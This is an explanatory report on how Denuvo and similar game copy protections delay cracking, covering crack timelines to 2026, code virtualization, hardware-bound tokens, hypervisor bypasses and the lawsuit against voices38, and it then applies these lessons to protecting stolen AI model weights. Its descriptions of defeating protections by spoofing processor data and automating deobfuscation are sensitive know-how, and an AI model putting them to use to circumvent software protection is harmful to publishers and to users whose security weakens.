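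In 2010, Ubisoft introduced a system that required a constant internet connection, even for single-player games. To keep part of the game out of customers' hands, *Assassin's Creed II* fetched data from Ubisoft's servers as the player advanced. Pirates announced a crack of another game with the system, *Silent Hunter 5*, within a day of its release, but Ubisoft replied that the pirated version was incomplete. For *Assassin's Creed II*, pirates first collected the servers' responses and built a substitute server. A crack that needed no server followed in April, about seven weeks after the game came out. The system had held through most of the sales window, but it locked out paying customers whenever the servers failed.

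Copy protection on music software can also hold for a long time. Steinberg's Cubase, a program for recording and arranging music, ran only with a hardware key plugged into the computer. Crackers defeated the key in one version in the mid-2000s, but some later versions went for years without a public crack. This may be due as much to a lack of interest among skilled crackers as to the strength of the key, since Cubase has far fewer users than a big game.

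### Denuvo from 2014 to 2019

On 1 December 2014, the group 3DM announced that it would release cracks for the first three games with Denuvo. The announcement came 69 days after the release of *FIFA 15*, 34 days after *Lords of the Fallen* and 13 days after *Dragon Age: Inquisition*. Accounts that give about two weeks for *Dragon Age* appear to count to this announcement, since a public crack took about five weeks and at first worked on only some computers. *Dragon Age* had the shortest time to crack mainly because 3DM had already done much of the work when the game came out.

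Denuvo then changed its protection, and crackers made little progress for well over a year. 3DM stopped work on *Just Cause 3*, released in December 2015. In February 2016, the group said it would crack no games for a year, to see whether sales would rise. *Rise of the Tomb Raider* had then been on sale for less than two weeks, so 3DM, the best-known group, was not working on it for most of the 194 days before it was cracked.

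In early August 2016, a young Bulgarian programmer who called himself Voksi used the free demo of *Doom* to trick the activation system into accepting other games, including *Rise of the Tomb Raider*. This loophole depended on the companies' servers, so they were able to close it within days. A few days later, the Italian group CPY released a full crack of *Rise of the Tomb Raider* that nobody could withdraw. In early 2017, CPY cracked *Just Cause 3*, more than a year after its release.

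In January 2017, CPY cracked *Resident Evil 7* in five days. By that autumn, crackers had broken *Total War: Warhammer II*, *FIFA 18*, *Middle-earth: Shadow of War* and *South Park: The Fractured but Whole* on the day each came out. Schneier on Security's *Denuvo DRM Cracked within a Day of Release* (2017) called Denuvo probably the best protection for games and noted that crackers regularly beat it within a day. It also mentioned rumours of a new version that might give publishers more time.

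For *Assassin's Creed Origins*, Ubisoft wrapped Denuvo in VMProtect, a commercial tool that translates code into instructions for an invented processor. The cracking group CPY took about 99 days to crack the game. *South Park*, released ten days earlier, was cracked on its release day, so the additional VMProtect layer seems to account for the longer delay.

Denuvo also had a successor ready in 2018 when CPY beat the version that crackers called 4.8, according to *Denuvo Responds to 4.8 Bypass with Updated 5.0 Protection*. Voksi analysed the hardware checks in the 4.7 and 4.8 builds for two months, and in July he announced that he had beaten an even newer version, as Techdirt's *Latest Denuvo Version Cracked Again By One Solo Hacker* reported. He was 21 and did much of the cracking of Denuvo games alone. Later that month, Bulgarian police seized his computers after Denuvo complained, and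 he stopped.

Newer versions were not always harder to crack. In November 2018, someone using the name FCKDRM cracked version 5.2, and with it *Mega Man 11* and the just-released *Football Manager 2019*. According to TechPowerUp, *Monster Hunter: World*, *FIFA 19* and *Shadow of the Tomb Raider*, which used the older version 4.9, were still uncracked. A few days later, *Hitman 2* was cracked three days before its official release. Customers who had ordered it in advance could already play it, so the protection failed as soon as crackers could buy the game, rather than before.

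In early 2019, the copy protection on *Resident Evil 2*, *Metro Exodus* and *Devil May Cry 5* lasted less than a week. *Rage 2* did worse because its publisher, Bethesda, put Denuvo in the Steam version but not in the version in its own shop, so pirates used the unprotected one. Bethesda removed Denuvo from the Steam version two days later.

### The quiet years, 2020 to 2025

After several updates to Denuvo, most of the games it protected between 2020 and 2025 either stayed uncracked or were cracked long after their release. Tom's Hardware attributes this partly to how few people were trying to crack Denuvo. Apparently only two were active in that time, first someone called Empress and then voices38. The work took skill, patience and a lot of free time, and few people had all three and were willing to do it without pay.

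Empress cracked *Hogwarts Legacy* about 12 days after its release in February 2023, but she stopped releasing cracks later that year. In late 2025 her followers circulated a farewell statement that cited poor health and disillusionment with the piracy scene. Encrypt-Keeper, an anonymous commenter on the forum site Lemmy, counted only three genuine Denuvo cracks between her departure and the arrival of voices38. The count left out *Dragon's Dogma 2*, which pirates had obtained through a leaked development build. A forum comment is weak evidence for an exact number, but this one agrees with Tom's Hardware's general account.

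*Hogwarts Legacy* later appeared again, among the games that voices38 had cracked. Publishers update their games for years, and each update can carry a new copy of the protection. A pirate who wants the latest version may have to wait again, and a list of recent cracks may include games first cracked years earlier. Only the first public crack counts towards the time to crack.

### What an uncracked game shows

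A game may stay uncracked because the protection is strong or because nobody has attacked it. The usual measure does not separate these. If *Q* is the time before a capable person starts on a game, and *W* is the time the work takes, then

time to crack = *Q* + *W*

Only *W* measures the protection's strength. *Q* depends on how many crackers there are, what they like and what else they have to do.

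A cracker's backlog can make protection look as if it is getting stronger. Suppose publishers release a protected game every 10 days, and one cracker breaks them in order of release, taking 30 days for each. The first game lasts 30 days. The second comes out on day 10, but the cracker starts it on day 30 and finishes on day 60, so it lasts 50 days. The tenth lasts 210 days, although it needs the same 30 days of work. After 300 days, the cracker has broken 10 of the 30 games. With three crackers, no game would last more than 30 days.

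A short time to crack is therefore more informative than a long one. If a cracker first gets a game on release day and cracks it 41 days later, the work on that game took at most 41 days. If he cracks it after 300 days, he may have worked on it for most of a year or for one weekend. But what a cracker learns from one game helps with the next, so a same-day crack shows how little extra work the new game needed and leaves out the time already spent understanding the protection.

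How long a protection lasts also depends on which games crackers choose to work on. They may prefer famous games, which would make the protection on small games look stronger than it is. They may also prefer games with the weakest protection, or games they want to play. Volckmann found no connection between a game's price or ratings and how soon it was cracked. This is evidence against some of these preferences, but it doesn't show that someone was trying to crack every game.

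Encrypt-Keeper disputed another commenter's claim in the same discussion that only a lack of interest now kept games uncracked. After Empress cracked the remake of *Resident Evil 4* in 2023, Encrypt-Keeper replied, its later updates stayed uncracked for three years. When Capcom removed Denuvo in 2026, the group RUNE released the latest version the same day. RUNE evidently wanted the game, so Denuvo had presumably stopped it until then. If so, lack of interest was not what kept games uncracked in those years. Plenty of pirates wanted them, but only one or two people could get past the protection.

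Counting too early creates another error. In November 2018, The Escapist counted 111 games with Denuvo and reported that crackers had broken just over two thirds. Most of the others were recent. Averaging how long only the cracked games lasted would have made Denuvo look weaker than it was, because the games that last longest enter the average last. If three games come out on the same day and last 10, 20 and 300 days, someone who counts after 100 days gets an average of 15 days for the two cracked games, but the average for all three is 110. Treating the uncracked games as permanently safe would make Denuvo look stronger than it was. Statisticians instead count each uncracked game as having lasted at least as long as it has been on sale.

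That correction works only if nothing else removes games from the count. Publishers often remove Denuvo after six months or a year, and after that nobody has a reason to crack those games. If publishers remove it earlier from games they think are about to be cracked, the record loses the games whose protection would have failed next.

This matters little to a game publisher, which profits from 200 days without a crack whether the code was strong or the cracker was busy. But a developer of AI models can't use that figure for its own planning. Someone who wants a particular model won't work through a list of games first, so *Q* could be close to zero, and the developer would have to rely on *W*.

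### Bypasses and cracks in 2026

In December 2025, the group MKDev demonstrated a hypervisor bypass, which runs beneath Windows and feeds Denuvo false information. The demonstration used *Persona 5 Royal*, which had been out on PC for three years, and included documentation of how the method worked. Others applied the method to newer games, the first notable one being *Borderlands 4*, according to Tom's Hardware.

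Within a few months, pirates were using the method on new releases. They had *Resident Evil Requiem* an hour after it came out on 27 February and *Crimson Desert* on its first day. They also used it on older games, among which The FPS Review's *Denuvo Has Been Broken* lists *Assassin's Creed Shadows*, whose protection had held for about a year. A group called DenuvOwO released many of these bypasses. TechSpot reported tens of new ones every day, but that pace can't have lasted long, because the group's total by September was a little over 60 games.

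PCGamesN reported a bypass of *Pragmata*, another Capcom game, two days before its launch, and DSOGaming wrote about it the next day. DSOGaming considered this a much heavier blow than a bypass of a game already on sale. It is also worse for the publisher, because people who had planned to buy the game on the first day could already get it for free.

At about the same time, according to PCGamesN, a Reddit forum that tracks cracks, CrackWatch, claimed that pirates had cracked or bypassed every Denuvo game except those for virtual reality headsets. Even if the claim was slightly wrong, the bypasses of 2026 ended the protection of dozens of games on about the same date, whatever the games' age. One game's protection might have lasted four years and another's less than a day, but because the same invention ended both, the difference doesn't show which game had the better protection.

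The stronger versions that Irdeto had promised in March did not end the bypasses. Pirates bypassed *Assassin's Creed Black Flag Resynced* in July, the month of its release. That month, DenuvOwO and a partner also published a method for Linux that did not need a full hypervisor on newer processors. A hardware website listed 173 games that worked with it. Players who used it did not have to switch off Windows' defences, so they no longer had one of the main reasons to avoid a bypass.

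Meanwhile, voices38 produced full cracks that removed the protection from *Doom: The Dark Ages* in March, about 300 days after its release, and from *Requiem* in April. Flores counts 41 days from *Requiem*'s release to its crack in *A Denuvo Game From 2026 Has Been Fully Cracked By Pirates*, while Notebookcheck counts 40 in *Crimson Desert Denuvo DRM removed*. Flores also reports that voices38 found only two new features in *Requiem*'s version of Denuvo. That would explain why he cracked it so soon after *Doom*, since most of what he had learned still applied.

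In May, voices38 cracked *LEGO Batman: Legacy of the Dark Knight* on its release day, which nobody had managed with a Denuvo game since *Hitman 2* in 2018. He took about a month to crack *Pragmata* and two to crack *007 First Light*. *Crimson Desert* was reported cracked on 4 August, 138 days after its release. IO Interactive removed Denuvo from *007 First Light* only after the crack, according to Notebookcheck, and gave no reason. The early removal is therefore poor evidence that the company had planned to protect only the first weeks.

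*Статистика* ("Statistics"), on the Russian site PlayGround.ru, relays an average cracking time of 9 to 10 days for voices38 between 14 October 2025 and 4 August 2026. The headline counts 33 games and the text 39, which over those 294 days works out to one crack about every nine days or every seven and a half. The average reflects how often he released cracks, not how long the games had lasted, and many of them were years old.

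On 5 and 6 September, he released five more cracks in about a day, including *Star Wars Outlaws* and *Mortal Kombat 1*. None was for a game from 2026, according to Notebookcheck's *Mortal Kombat is 1 of 6 Denuvo games cracked in 24 hours*, so the publishers had probably lost little. A sixth crack that weekend, of *Far Cry 5*, was of more concern to Denuvo because it came from someone else, 0xZeOn, who had worked on Denuvo in 2023 and had now returned. If cracks are slow because few people can make them, one more such person could shorten the wait for many games.

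A third source of cracks appeared two weeks later, when RUNE released a version of *Assassin's Creed Mirage* without Denuvo or VMProtect, almost three years after the game came out. *Assassin's Creed Mirage Crack Removes Denuvo and VMProtect* (Kicevski, 2026) describes it as a proof of concept and contrasts it with recent work by voices38, which left Denuvo running in the background. Some people therefore call that work a bypass. This report counts it as a crack because voices38 changes the program itself so that the checks no longer matter. RUNE's crack of *Mirage* came after the one by voices38.

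RUNE's version also let DSOGaming compare the game's performance with and without its two protections, which players had long wanted to see. On one powerful computer, at a low resolution chosen to put the load on the processor, the game averaged 212 frames per second with the protections and 218 without them. Both versions stuttered. Kicevski thinks these results don't support blaming the protections, but leaves the cause of the stutters open and notes that other computers may behave differently.

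### The lawsuit against voices38

Denuvo filed its lawsuit in the federal court for Northern California on 14 September. It sued under a provision of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US law, that forbids breaking a digital lock on a copyrighted work. The company could not sue for copyright infringement because it does not own the games, but anyone harmed by a violation of the DMCA provision can sue. Denuvo argued that the cracks damage its whole business, Van der Sar reported.

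In its complaint, Denuvo asks for damages and an order forbidding voices38 to crack any current or future game that uses its software. Denuvo did not know who voices38 was, but it had identified a Discord account, a Reddit account and seven Steam profiles that it believed belonged to him. He replied on Reddit, "All is fine. Everything will continue as normal," according to VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing 'cracks' for 26 games* (2026).

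The suit's first visible effect was on DenuvOwO, a group it did not name. On 27 September, 13 days after the filing, word spread that the group had disbanded. A member had cited the legal action as a concern, according to TweakTown's *Piracy group behind hypervisor-based Denuvo bypasses disbands following Denuvo's lawsuit against voices38* (2026). For publishers, this was arguably a better result than stopping voices38, because the group's bypasses could arrive on release day, while most of his cracks of new games took a month or more. But others could take over without much difficulty if a forum user mentioned by Sobiraj (2026) in *DenuvOwO Cracks gehören nun offenkundig der Geschichte an* ("DenuvOwO cracks are now evidently history") is right that every release contained the source code of the bypass.

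On 16 October, the court allowed Denuvo to demand the account holders' details from Discord, Reddit and Valve, the owner of Steam. Van der Sar, in *Denuvo Fails to Unmask Game Cracker 'voices38', Eyes Private Tracker and Crypto*, describes the answers:

- Discord had only a deleted account, with no email address, phone number or internet address.
- Reddit raised eleven objections, including free speech and privacy law, and handed over nothing.
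- Valve supplied records for all seven Steam profiles. They had seven different email addresses, and the billing and login data pointed to countries including Germany, Brazil, India, Kazakhstan and the United States.

Someone had also emptied one of the Steam accounts on the day the court approved the demands. Denuvo took this as a sign that voices38 knew about the case, which his Reddit reply had already made clear.

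In late November, Denuvo told the court that it still had no name or address for voices38 and asked for 90 more days. It wants the new deadline to be 15 March, according to *Denuvo versus voices38* (Sobiraj, 2026). The company hopes to question email and internet providers and to trace the cryptocurrency addresses that voices38 publishes with his cracks. Sobiraj expects these efforts to fail as well. Denuvo could still ask for a judgment in his absence, which would make it easier to have accounts and download links removed, as Van der Sar noted when the case began.

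Voices38 has meanwhile continued, releasing a crack of *Atomfall* in October and one of *Phantom Blade Zero* in November. He released the second from a new Reddit account that spells his name with a zero.

### New releases at the end of 2026

A publisher that releases a game with Denuvo now faces two separate risks. One of them, a bypass on release day, is less certain than it was in the spring because the group behind many of the bypasses has gone, but the method is public and others could use it. Denuvo may also have closed some of the gaps, though the absence of a release-day bypass from one group would not show that it had.

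The risk of a full crack has probably grown since the quiet years. Crackers took 0, about 30, about 41, about 60 and at most 138 days to crack the five 2026 games in the table. The median is about six weeks, compared with about five months for the games in Volckmann's study. This comparison exaggerates the decline because it includes only games already cracked, and others from 2026 may still be uncracked. Even so, at least three of these big releases were cracked before the 60 days that Denuvo once named as its goal, and two of those three had a bypass by their first day on sale.

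Most of these cracks came from one person. New games could again stay uncracked for months, even if the protection doesn't improve, if Denuvo identifies him or he loses interest as Empress did. But if 0xZeOn and RUNE also turn to new releases, a game that would have had to wait for him may have someone working on it from the first day.

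## What the delay is made of, and why it can vanish at once

Denuvo delays a crack by giving the cracker a lot of work. It ties some of a game's data to one computer, translates parts of the code into an invented language and spreads checks through the rest. A skilled enough cracker can undo all of this, but has to repeat at least part of the work for every game.

### Tying a game to one computer

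Installing a protected game stores a unique activation token on the customer's computer, according to Notebookcheck. The token matches that machine's hardware. According to the Russian security site SecurityLab, Denuvo gives its protected functions the right constants only on the expected machine, rather than making a single comparison that a cracker could rewrite.

Suppose a sword in the game costs 60 coins and the customer's hardware produces the number 417. The server puts 477 in the token, and whenever the game needs the price, it calculates 477 − 417 = 60. On a friend's computer, whose hardware produces 502, the same token gives a price of −25. The game goes wrong without any line of code checking whether the copy is legal, so a cracker has to notice the fault, trace it to this calculation and work out the correct price. Real protections use longer numbers and harder arithmetic.

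A token that depends on more hardware details is harder to imitate, but it also fails more often on an honest buyer's computer. Notebookcheck reports that too many changes to a PC often lead to a 24-hour lockout. Some people who played *Pragmata* on Linux reached a five-machine limit without buying new hardware, because each new version of Proton, the software that runs Windows games on Linux, counted against the limit.

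### One addition in an invented language

Code virtualization translates parts of a program into instructions for a processor that does not exist. The protected game includes an interpreter, a small program that reads these instructions and carries them out on the real processor. According to *Loki* (Schloegel, Blazytko and colleagues, 2022), the commercial tools VMProtect and Themida work this way, and so do most copy protections for games.

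Suppose a game adds 5 to the player's coins. A PC processor can do this with one instruction. The invented processor needs four, because it keeps temporary values on a stack, where each new value goes on top of the last. The table gives made-up code numbers for the same addition in two games.

| Virtual instruction | Game A | Game B |
|---|---|---|
| Put the number of coins on the stack | 7 | 52 |
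| Put 5 on the stack | 31, 250 | 90, 8 |
| Add the top two values | 18 | 77 |
| Store the result as the number of coins | 64 | 18 |

The number 18 means "add" in game A and "store" in game B. Both games also disguise the 5. Game A's interpreter recovers it by subtracting 250 from 255, while game B's subtracts 3 from 8. A cracker who has learned to read game A still has to work out a new set of codes for game B.

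Real tools do much the same, as the reverse engineer Rolf Rolles (2009) described in *Unpacking Virtualization Obfuscators*. In one example, a single PC instruction with a complicated memory address becomes six virtual ones. The tools also destroy the original instructions, so a cracker who records the computer's memory while the game runs finds only the translation.

The interpreter is hard to read too. It has a separate routine, or handler, for each virtual instruction, and the tools pad the handlers with instructions that do nothing useful. Schloegel and colleagues counted an average of 69 real instructions per handler in VMProtect's fastest setting and 243 in Themida's strongest. At 69 each, the four steps above would take 276 instructions instead of one. *XuanJia* (2026) explains that tools also tend to include as few different handlers as possible, so that nobody can reconstruct the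 whole language from one protected program.

Those extra instructions take time to run, so developers virtualize only certain functions, such as a licence check. They have to choose carefully because, according to Tom's Hardware, virtualization can undo weeks or even months of work spent making a game faster.

### Checks that depend on each other

According to SecurityLab, Denuvo's checks run in menus, while levels load and during fights, and they depend on each other. One check may calculate a value that another uses as a key to decrypt code. If a cracker removes the first check, the game may fail several minutes later in a different place. Some code is readable in memory only briefly before the game erases or re-encrypts it, so a single snapshot of memory will miss some of the code.

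If a game has 500 checks and a cracker has a 99 per cent chance of finding each one, he will miss five on average, and his chance of finding them all is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent. The second figure assumes that finding one check does not help him find the others. If the checks look alike, he can write a tool that searches for the pattern, so a seller has to vary the checks as well as add more of them. *VirtSC* (2019) combines virtualization with checksums like those Gavin Dodd scattered through *Spyro*.

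Testing takes time too. In *Voices38 brachte fünf Denuvo-Cracks auf einen Streich* ("Voices38 delivered five Denuvo cracks at a stroke"), Sobiraj (2026) reports that voices38 apparently tests his cracks on several computers bought with donations. He had to issue a corrected crack of *Anno 1800* because an older version of one of his tools caused crashes on some machines.

### How much of the work repeats with each game

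If every game had a completely different protection, a cracker would start from nothing each time. *Hiding in the Particles* (2020) counts this as one of virtualization's main strengths, because the tools randomly generate the language and handlers for each program, and knowledge of one is of little use for the next.

Rolles found that much more carried over from one protected program to the next. The random languages come from a few templates, so a skilled person needs to study the interpreter "only once per virtualization obfuscator". The free version of VMProtect used nearly the same language in every program. The paid version varied more, mainly by adding different useless instructions to the handlers, but Rolles's software could still recognise them. He needed about 5,000 lines of code to deal with the differences between programs and another 1,000 to translate the virtual instructions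 into a simpler form. In his main example, the result was almost identical to the original code. He was studying malware, whose writers use the same tools to hide it from antivirus companies.

The time a crack takes can therefore be split into two parts. Let *k* be the days a cracker needs to understand a new version of the protection, and *g* the days he needs to apply that knowledge to one game. The first game takes *k* + *g* days, and *n* games with the same version take

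*k* + *n*·*g*

If *k* is 60 days and *g* is 8, the first game takes 68 days and each later one takes 8. Ten games take 140 days, compared with 680 if each had an entirely new protection. Denuvo can raise *g* with random variation, which takes little work once the software exists. Its engineers have to design something new to make crackers go through *k* again. SecurityLab says one update can make months of a cracker's work worthless, but an update that adds as little as the one for *Resident Evil Requiem* will not.

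Sobiraj says that Voices38 keeps adapting his own tools to different generations of Denuvo, but is sure that Voices38 still does most of the work by hand. The delay that publishers pay for is mostly the time a few skilled people need to do this work, and every protected game gives them more to do.

### Automating the analysis

Researchers have tried to replace some of that labour with software. *Syntia*, a tool that Blazytko and colleagues presented in 2017, makes no attempt to read a handler's code. It supplies inputs, records the outputs and searches for a simple formula that gives the same results. Schloegel and colleagues illustrate the idea with the expression

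(*x* ⊕ *y*) + 2·(*x* ∧ *y*)

Here ⊕ adds two binary numbers without carrying, and ∧ marks the positions where both have a 1, which produce the missing carries. For 10 and 13, the two parts are 7 and 8, so the result is 7 + 2·8 = 23. After a few such tests, the software can guess that the formula is just *x* + *y*. Making the expression longer does not help the defender much, because the outputs stay the same.

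*Syntia* worked out 489 of 500 random expressions disguised in this way. It also succeeded more than 94 per cent of the time with arithmetic instructions from protected code. *AI-based Blackbox Code Deobfuscation* (2021) reports that Syntia had worked on VMProtect and Themida, but notes that such methods are rarely guaranteed to be correct or to find every answer. A formula can match every input tried and still be wrong for others. Analysts who only want to understand the code can accept an occasional mistake, but a mistake in a crack may crash the game.

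Even a much simpler method removes much of the padding. Schloegel and colleagues ran a standard clean-up that deletes instructions whose results the program never uses. It removed 51 to 56 per cent of the instructions in VMProtect's and Themida's handlers, and the strongest settings did no better than the fastest. For *Loki*, their own protection, it removed only about 1 per cent.

*Loki* also resists the search for simple formulas, because each handler combines several operations and often has no simple equivalent. The search succeeded on 19 per cent of its handlers, compared with 67 per cent for Tigress, a protection tool popular with researchers. A person would have to study the rest by hand. *Loki*'s designers wanted to ensure that automatic tools would give that person no significant advantage, not to stop manual analysis altogether.

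These percentages cannot be converted into days of protection for a game, because the clean-up figures come from five cryptographic programs and none of the results measures how long a working crack takes to produce. The results do show that neither side has a permanent advantage. *Syntia* made a common way of disguising code nearly useless in its tests, and five years later *Loki* restored much of the difficulty.

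Language models could take over other parts of the work, such as reading unfamiliar code and guessing its purpose. To train one for this, a researcher needs many samples of virtualized code paired with the originals. Anyone with a protection tool can produce these pairs by protecting known code and keeping both versions. *Towards LLM-Based Analysis of Virtualization-Obfuscated Code through Automated Data Generation* (2026) uses automatically generated data.

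In September 2026, Sobiraj called software that cracks a game entirely by itself "total unrealistisch" (totally unrealistic), but he was discussing voices38's own tools and cited no tests of language models. His forecast looks risky now that a model like Claude Mythos Preview can find flaws in every major operating system, which also requires understanding large amounts of complicated code. If models became good at cracking games, *k* and *g* would fall and many more people could attempt a crack, so cracking would no longer depend on a few experts. Denuvo could use the same models to design new versions more often. Automation already helps defenders create variety. Tigress used only 16 different disguised expressions in 7,000 handlers, because people had written its rules by hand, while *Loki* generated about 5,500.

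### Why one method worked on almost every game

The hypervisor bypass makes nearly all this labour unnecessary because it deceives the game's code instead of changing it.

PC software runs at different levels of privilege. Ordinary programs run in ring 3, which has the least, and the core of Windows runs in ring 0. A hypervisor runs beneath both, at a level informally called ring −1. Companies use hypervisors to run several operating systems on one machine, and Windows uses one for some of its own security. Tom's Hardware points out that Denuvo runs in ring 3, like any other application.

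To recognise a computer, Denuvo requests data about the processor and measures how long certain operations take. A hypervisor can intercept the requests and return different data. In the sword example, it would return 417 on every pirate's machine, so the price would always come out at 60. The virtualized code would run correctly and the 500 checks would pass, even though nobody had read the code or found the checks. According to SecurityLab, this method lets attackers target a few sources of data instead of thousands of places in the code.

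This is a class break, a single method that defeats every product with the same protection. With the invented figures used earlier, cracking 50 games one by one takes 60 + 50·8 = 460 days. If a bypass takes 100 days to develop and a quarter of a day to adapt to each game, all 50 take about 113 days, and the next game takes a quarter of a day instead of eight. Nobody has published the real figures, but pirates had bypasses of almost every Denuvo game within about four months of the first demonstration.

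Crackers still had to do some work for each game. TechSpot reported that *Mega Man Star Force Legacy Collection* took a few days to crack, rather than hours. Early bypasses also ran better on AMD processors than on Intel ones, according to TorrentFreak's *Game Pirates Beat Denuvo with Hypervisor Bypasses* (2026).

Denuvo had varied the languages, handlers and checks from game to game, but all of them relied on the processor returning accurate information, so adding more checks of the same kind would not have helped. The idea of working undetected beneath a protection was also 17 years old by the time of the Denuvo bypass. Rolles mentioned a 2008 research tool called Azure that used a hypervisor to watch protected programs without being noticed, though it did not feed them false data.

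Denuvo could close the 2016 activation loophole from its own servers, but it cannot remove a hypervisor that runs on the pirate's computer. The company can only change the protection in new games and updates, and pirates can keep the old versions.

### What the bypass costs the people who use it

Early users of the bypasses had to weaken their computers' security. According to Tom's Hardware's *Denuvo has been cracked, company promises countermeasures against new DRM bypasses*, they had to turn off the feature that isolates Windows' security functions from the rest of the system and the protection for stored login details. They also had to let Windows load drivers without a valid signature. The first versions also required them to disable Secure Boot, which checks the software that starts the computer.

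Players then installed a hypervisor from strangers. Malicious software at that level could read everything on the computer, and antivirus programs would probably miss it. Even a hypervisor written in good faith could contain a flaw that someone else exploits. An administrator of the piracy forum where much of the development took place warned that such a flaw "could instantly provide maximum and undetectable access to your system". Players can turn the protections back on after each session, but they have to restart the computer to do so, and Tom's Hardware doubts that many will bother.

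Irdeto has an interest in stressing these dangers, but the pirates warn of them too. The forum requires developers to follow strict rules, and TorrentFreak knew of no major incident by the end of March. Such attacks are hard to detect, so the lack of reports in the first few months is only mildly reassuring.

The bypass's security risk deterred pirates less as the method improved, so publishers would have had less reason to rely on that risk. FitGirl, who repackages pirated games into smaller downloads, at first refused to distribute any bypass that required users to disable security features, but changed her mind once Secure Boot could stay on. By April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Denuvo has been cracked in all single-player games it previously protected*, players still had to keep one memory protection off, but they had to suspend the signature check only while starting the game.

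### Irdeto's reply

At the end of March, Irdeto's head of communications, Daniel Butschek, told TorrentFreak that the company was preparing stronger versions for the affected games and that players would see no loss of performance. He ruled out moving Denuvo into ring −1 or deeper into the core of Windows, saying "that is not the direction we're pursuing". Such a move would have given Denuvo a better view of the hypervisor, but it would also have given a copy protection company extensive control over paying customers' computers, and players had already rejected StarForce's driver.

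Butschek did not say what the new versions would do instead. HotHardware expected Denuvo to look for a hypervisor through the processor's identifiers or through small delays in its responses. But a hypervisor can falsify the identifiers and adjust time measurements to hide the delays. Denuvo can't refuse to run whenever it detects a hypervisor, because many honest customers run Microsoft's. Kirigiri, one of the developers of the bypass, argued that a program in ring 3 will never reliably detect something beneath Windows. He may be right about any single test, but Denuvo could still delay pirates somewhat by changing its tests often, since they would have to find and defeat each new one.

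Another reply keeps part of the protection on servers the pirate doesn't control. In April, the publisher 2K reportedly added a token that expires after 14 days to *NBA 2K25*, *NBA 2K26* and *Marvel's Midnight Suns*. The game then won't load until the player goes online to get another, according to Video Games Chronicle's *As hackers say they've cracked Denuvo DRM*. The new token has to come from Denuvo's servers, and a hypervisor on the pirate's computer can't produce it. A cracker could still remove the code that requires the token, but that is the slow, game-by-game work that the bypass had made unnecessary.

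This burdens customers in a way that Denuvo had previously avoided. Players who had activated a game could often stay offline for months, but now a long journey or a server failure could lock them out. FitGirl suggested that Irdeto might go further and require a daily check, which would make this worse.

### What past delays can predict

Past crack times measure how long attackers needed with the methods they had. They can help a publisher estimate how long the next game's protection will last if crackers still have to study each game by hand, but they are little help in predicting when someone will find a method that avoids that work.

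Several years without a new class break are weak evidence that none is close. If the chance of one were 10 per cent each year, five years would still pass without one 59 per cent of the time. Even if the yearly chance were 30 per cent, this would happen 17 per cent of the time. A publisher that looked only at the long delays of 2020 to 2025 could not have told which of these risks it faced.

Class breaks also make it harder for a large publisher to spread its risk. If ten games each had an independent one in four chance of an early crack, as in the record up to 2022, all ten would be cracked early only about once in a million cases. A class break can lead to early cracks of all of them in a single season, as happened in 2026, leaving no games with lasting protection to make up for the losses.

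Anyone who relies on a delay therefore needs to know how long earlier copies lasted and what all the protected copies have in common. Games protected by Denuvo all depended on the processor's responses. Model weights on customers' machines may all depend on the design of one manufacturer's chip, and a flaw in that design could expose the weights in every building that uses the chip.

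## Whether a stolen model loses its power to do harm

If a flaw in one chip exposed model weights in many buildings at once, the damage would depend partly on the model's age. A model loses commercial value whenever a better or cheaper one goes on sale, but it remains just as useful for causing harm unless potential victims become harder to attack.

The extra harm from a theft is the difference between the harm attackers do with the stolen copy and the harm they would have done without it. That difference disappears once anyone can download an equally capable model for free, even if the stolen copy is still just as useful for misuse.

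Suppose a gang uses stolen weights to break into ten companies a month. After six months, another developer publishes an equally capable model. The gang continues at the same rate, but it could have carried out these later break-ins without the theft. The theft is therefore responsible for only the first 60 break-ins.

### How fast commercial value falls

A stolen copy saves its user the price of an equivalent service, and that price falls quickly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) compares the cost of reaching the same benchmark score at different dates and finds that it falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. The price therefore halves every 3.6 to 5.2 months, a little more slowly than the three-month halving assumed earlier for a model's commercial value.

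At those rates, a year of protection covers 80 to 90 per cent of a model's commercial value, but twelve weeks cover only 31 to 41 per cent. For the game in the earlier example, whose sales halve every three weeks, twelve weeks cover 94 per cent. So even a developer that cares only about revenue needs to protect a model for longer than a publisher needs to protect a game.

The market can also change suddenly. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights within two weeks. The model ranked above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in a general text comparison and cost 40 per cent less, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Opus 4.8 had been Anthropic's flagship until the previous month. Anyone who had stolen Opus 4.8 to sell a cheap copy would have faced a higher-ranked competitor that customers could soon run themselves.

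### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Evaluators measure how far an open-weight model lags behind closed models by finding the closed model it matches and counting the months between the two releases. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this for hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, from novice to expert level, and let them attack simulated company networks. The attack on one of these networks requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

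On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it ran fewer tests of that kind. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

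The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the same model. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) likewise rates the model's hacking ability as equal to Opus 4.6's, but rates its general ability as equal to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI had earlier judged another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, to be further behind. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of general ability and has a similar index for hacking.

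| Evaluator and date | Open-weight model | Ability | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best available | General | about 3 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | about 8 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best since January 2026 | General | 4 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
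| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

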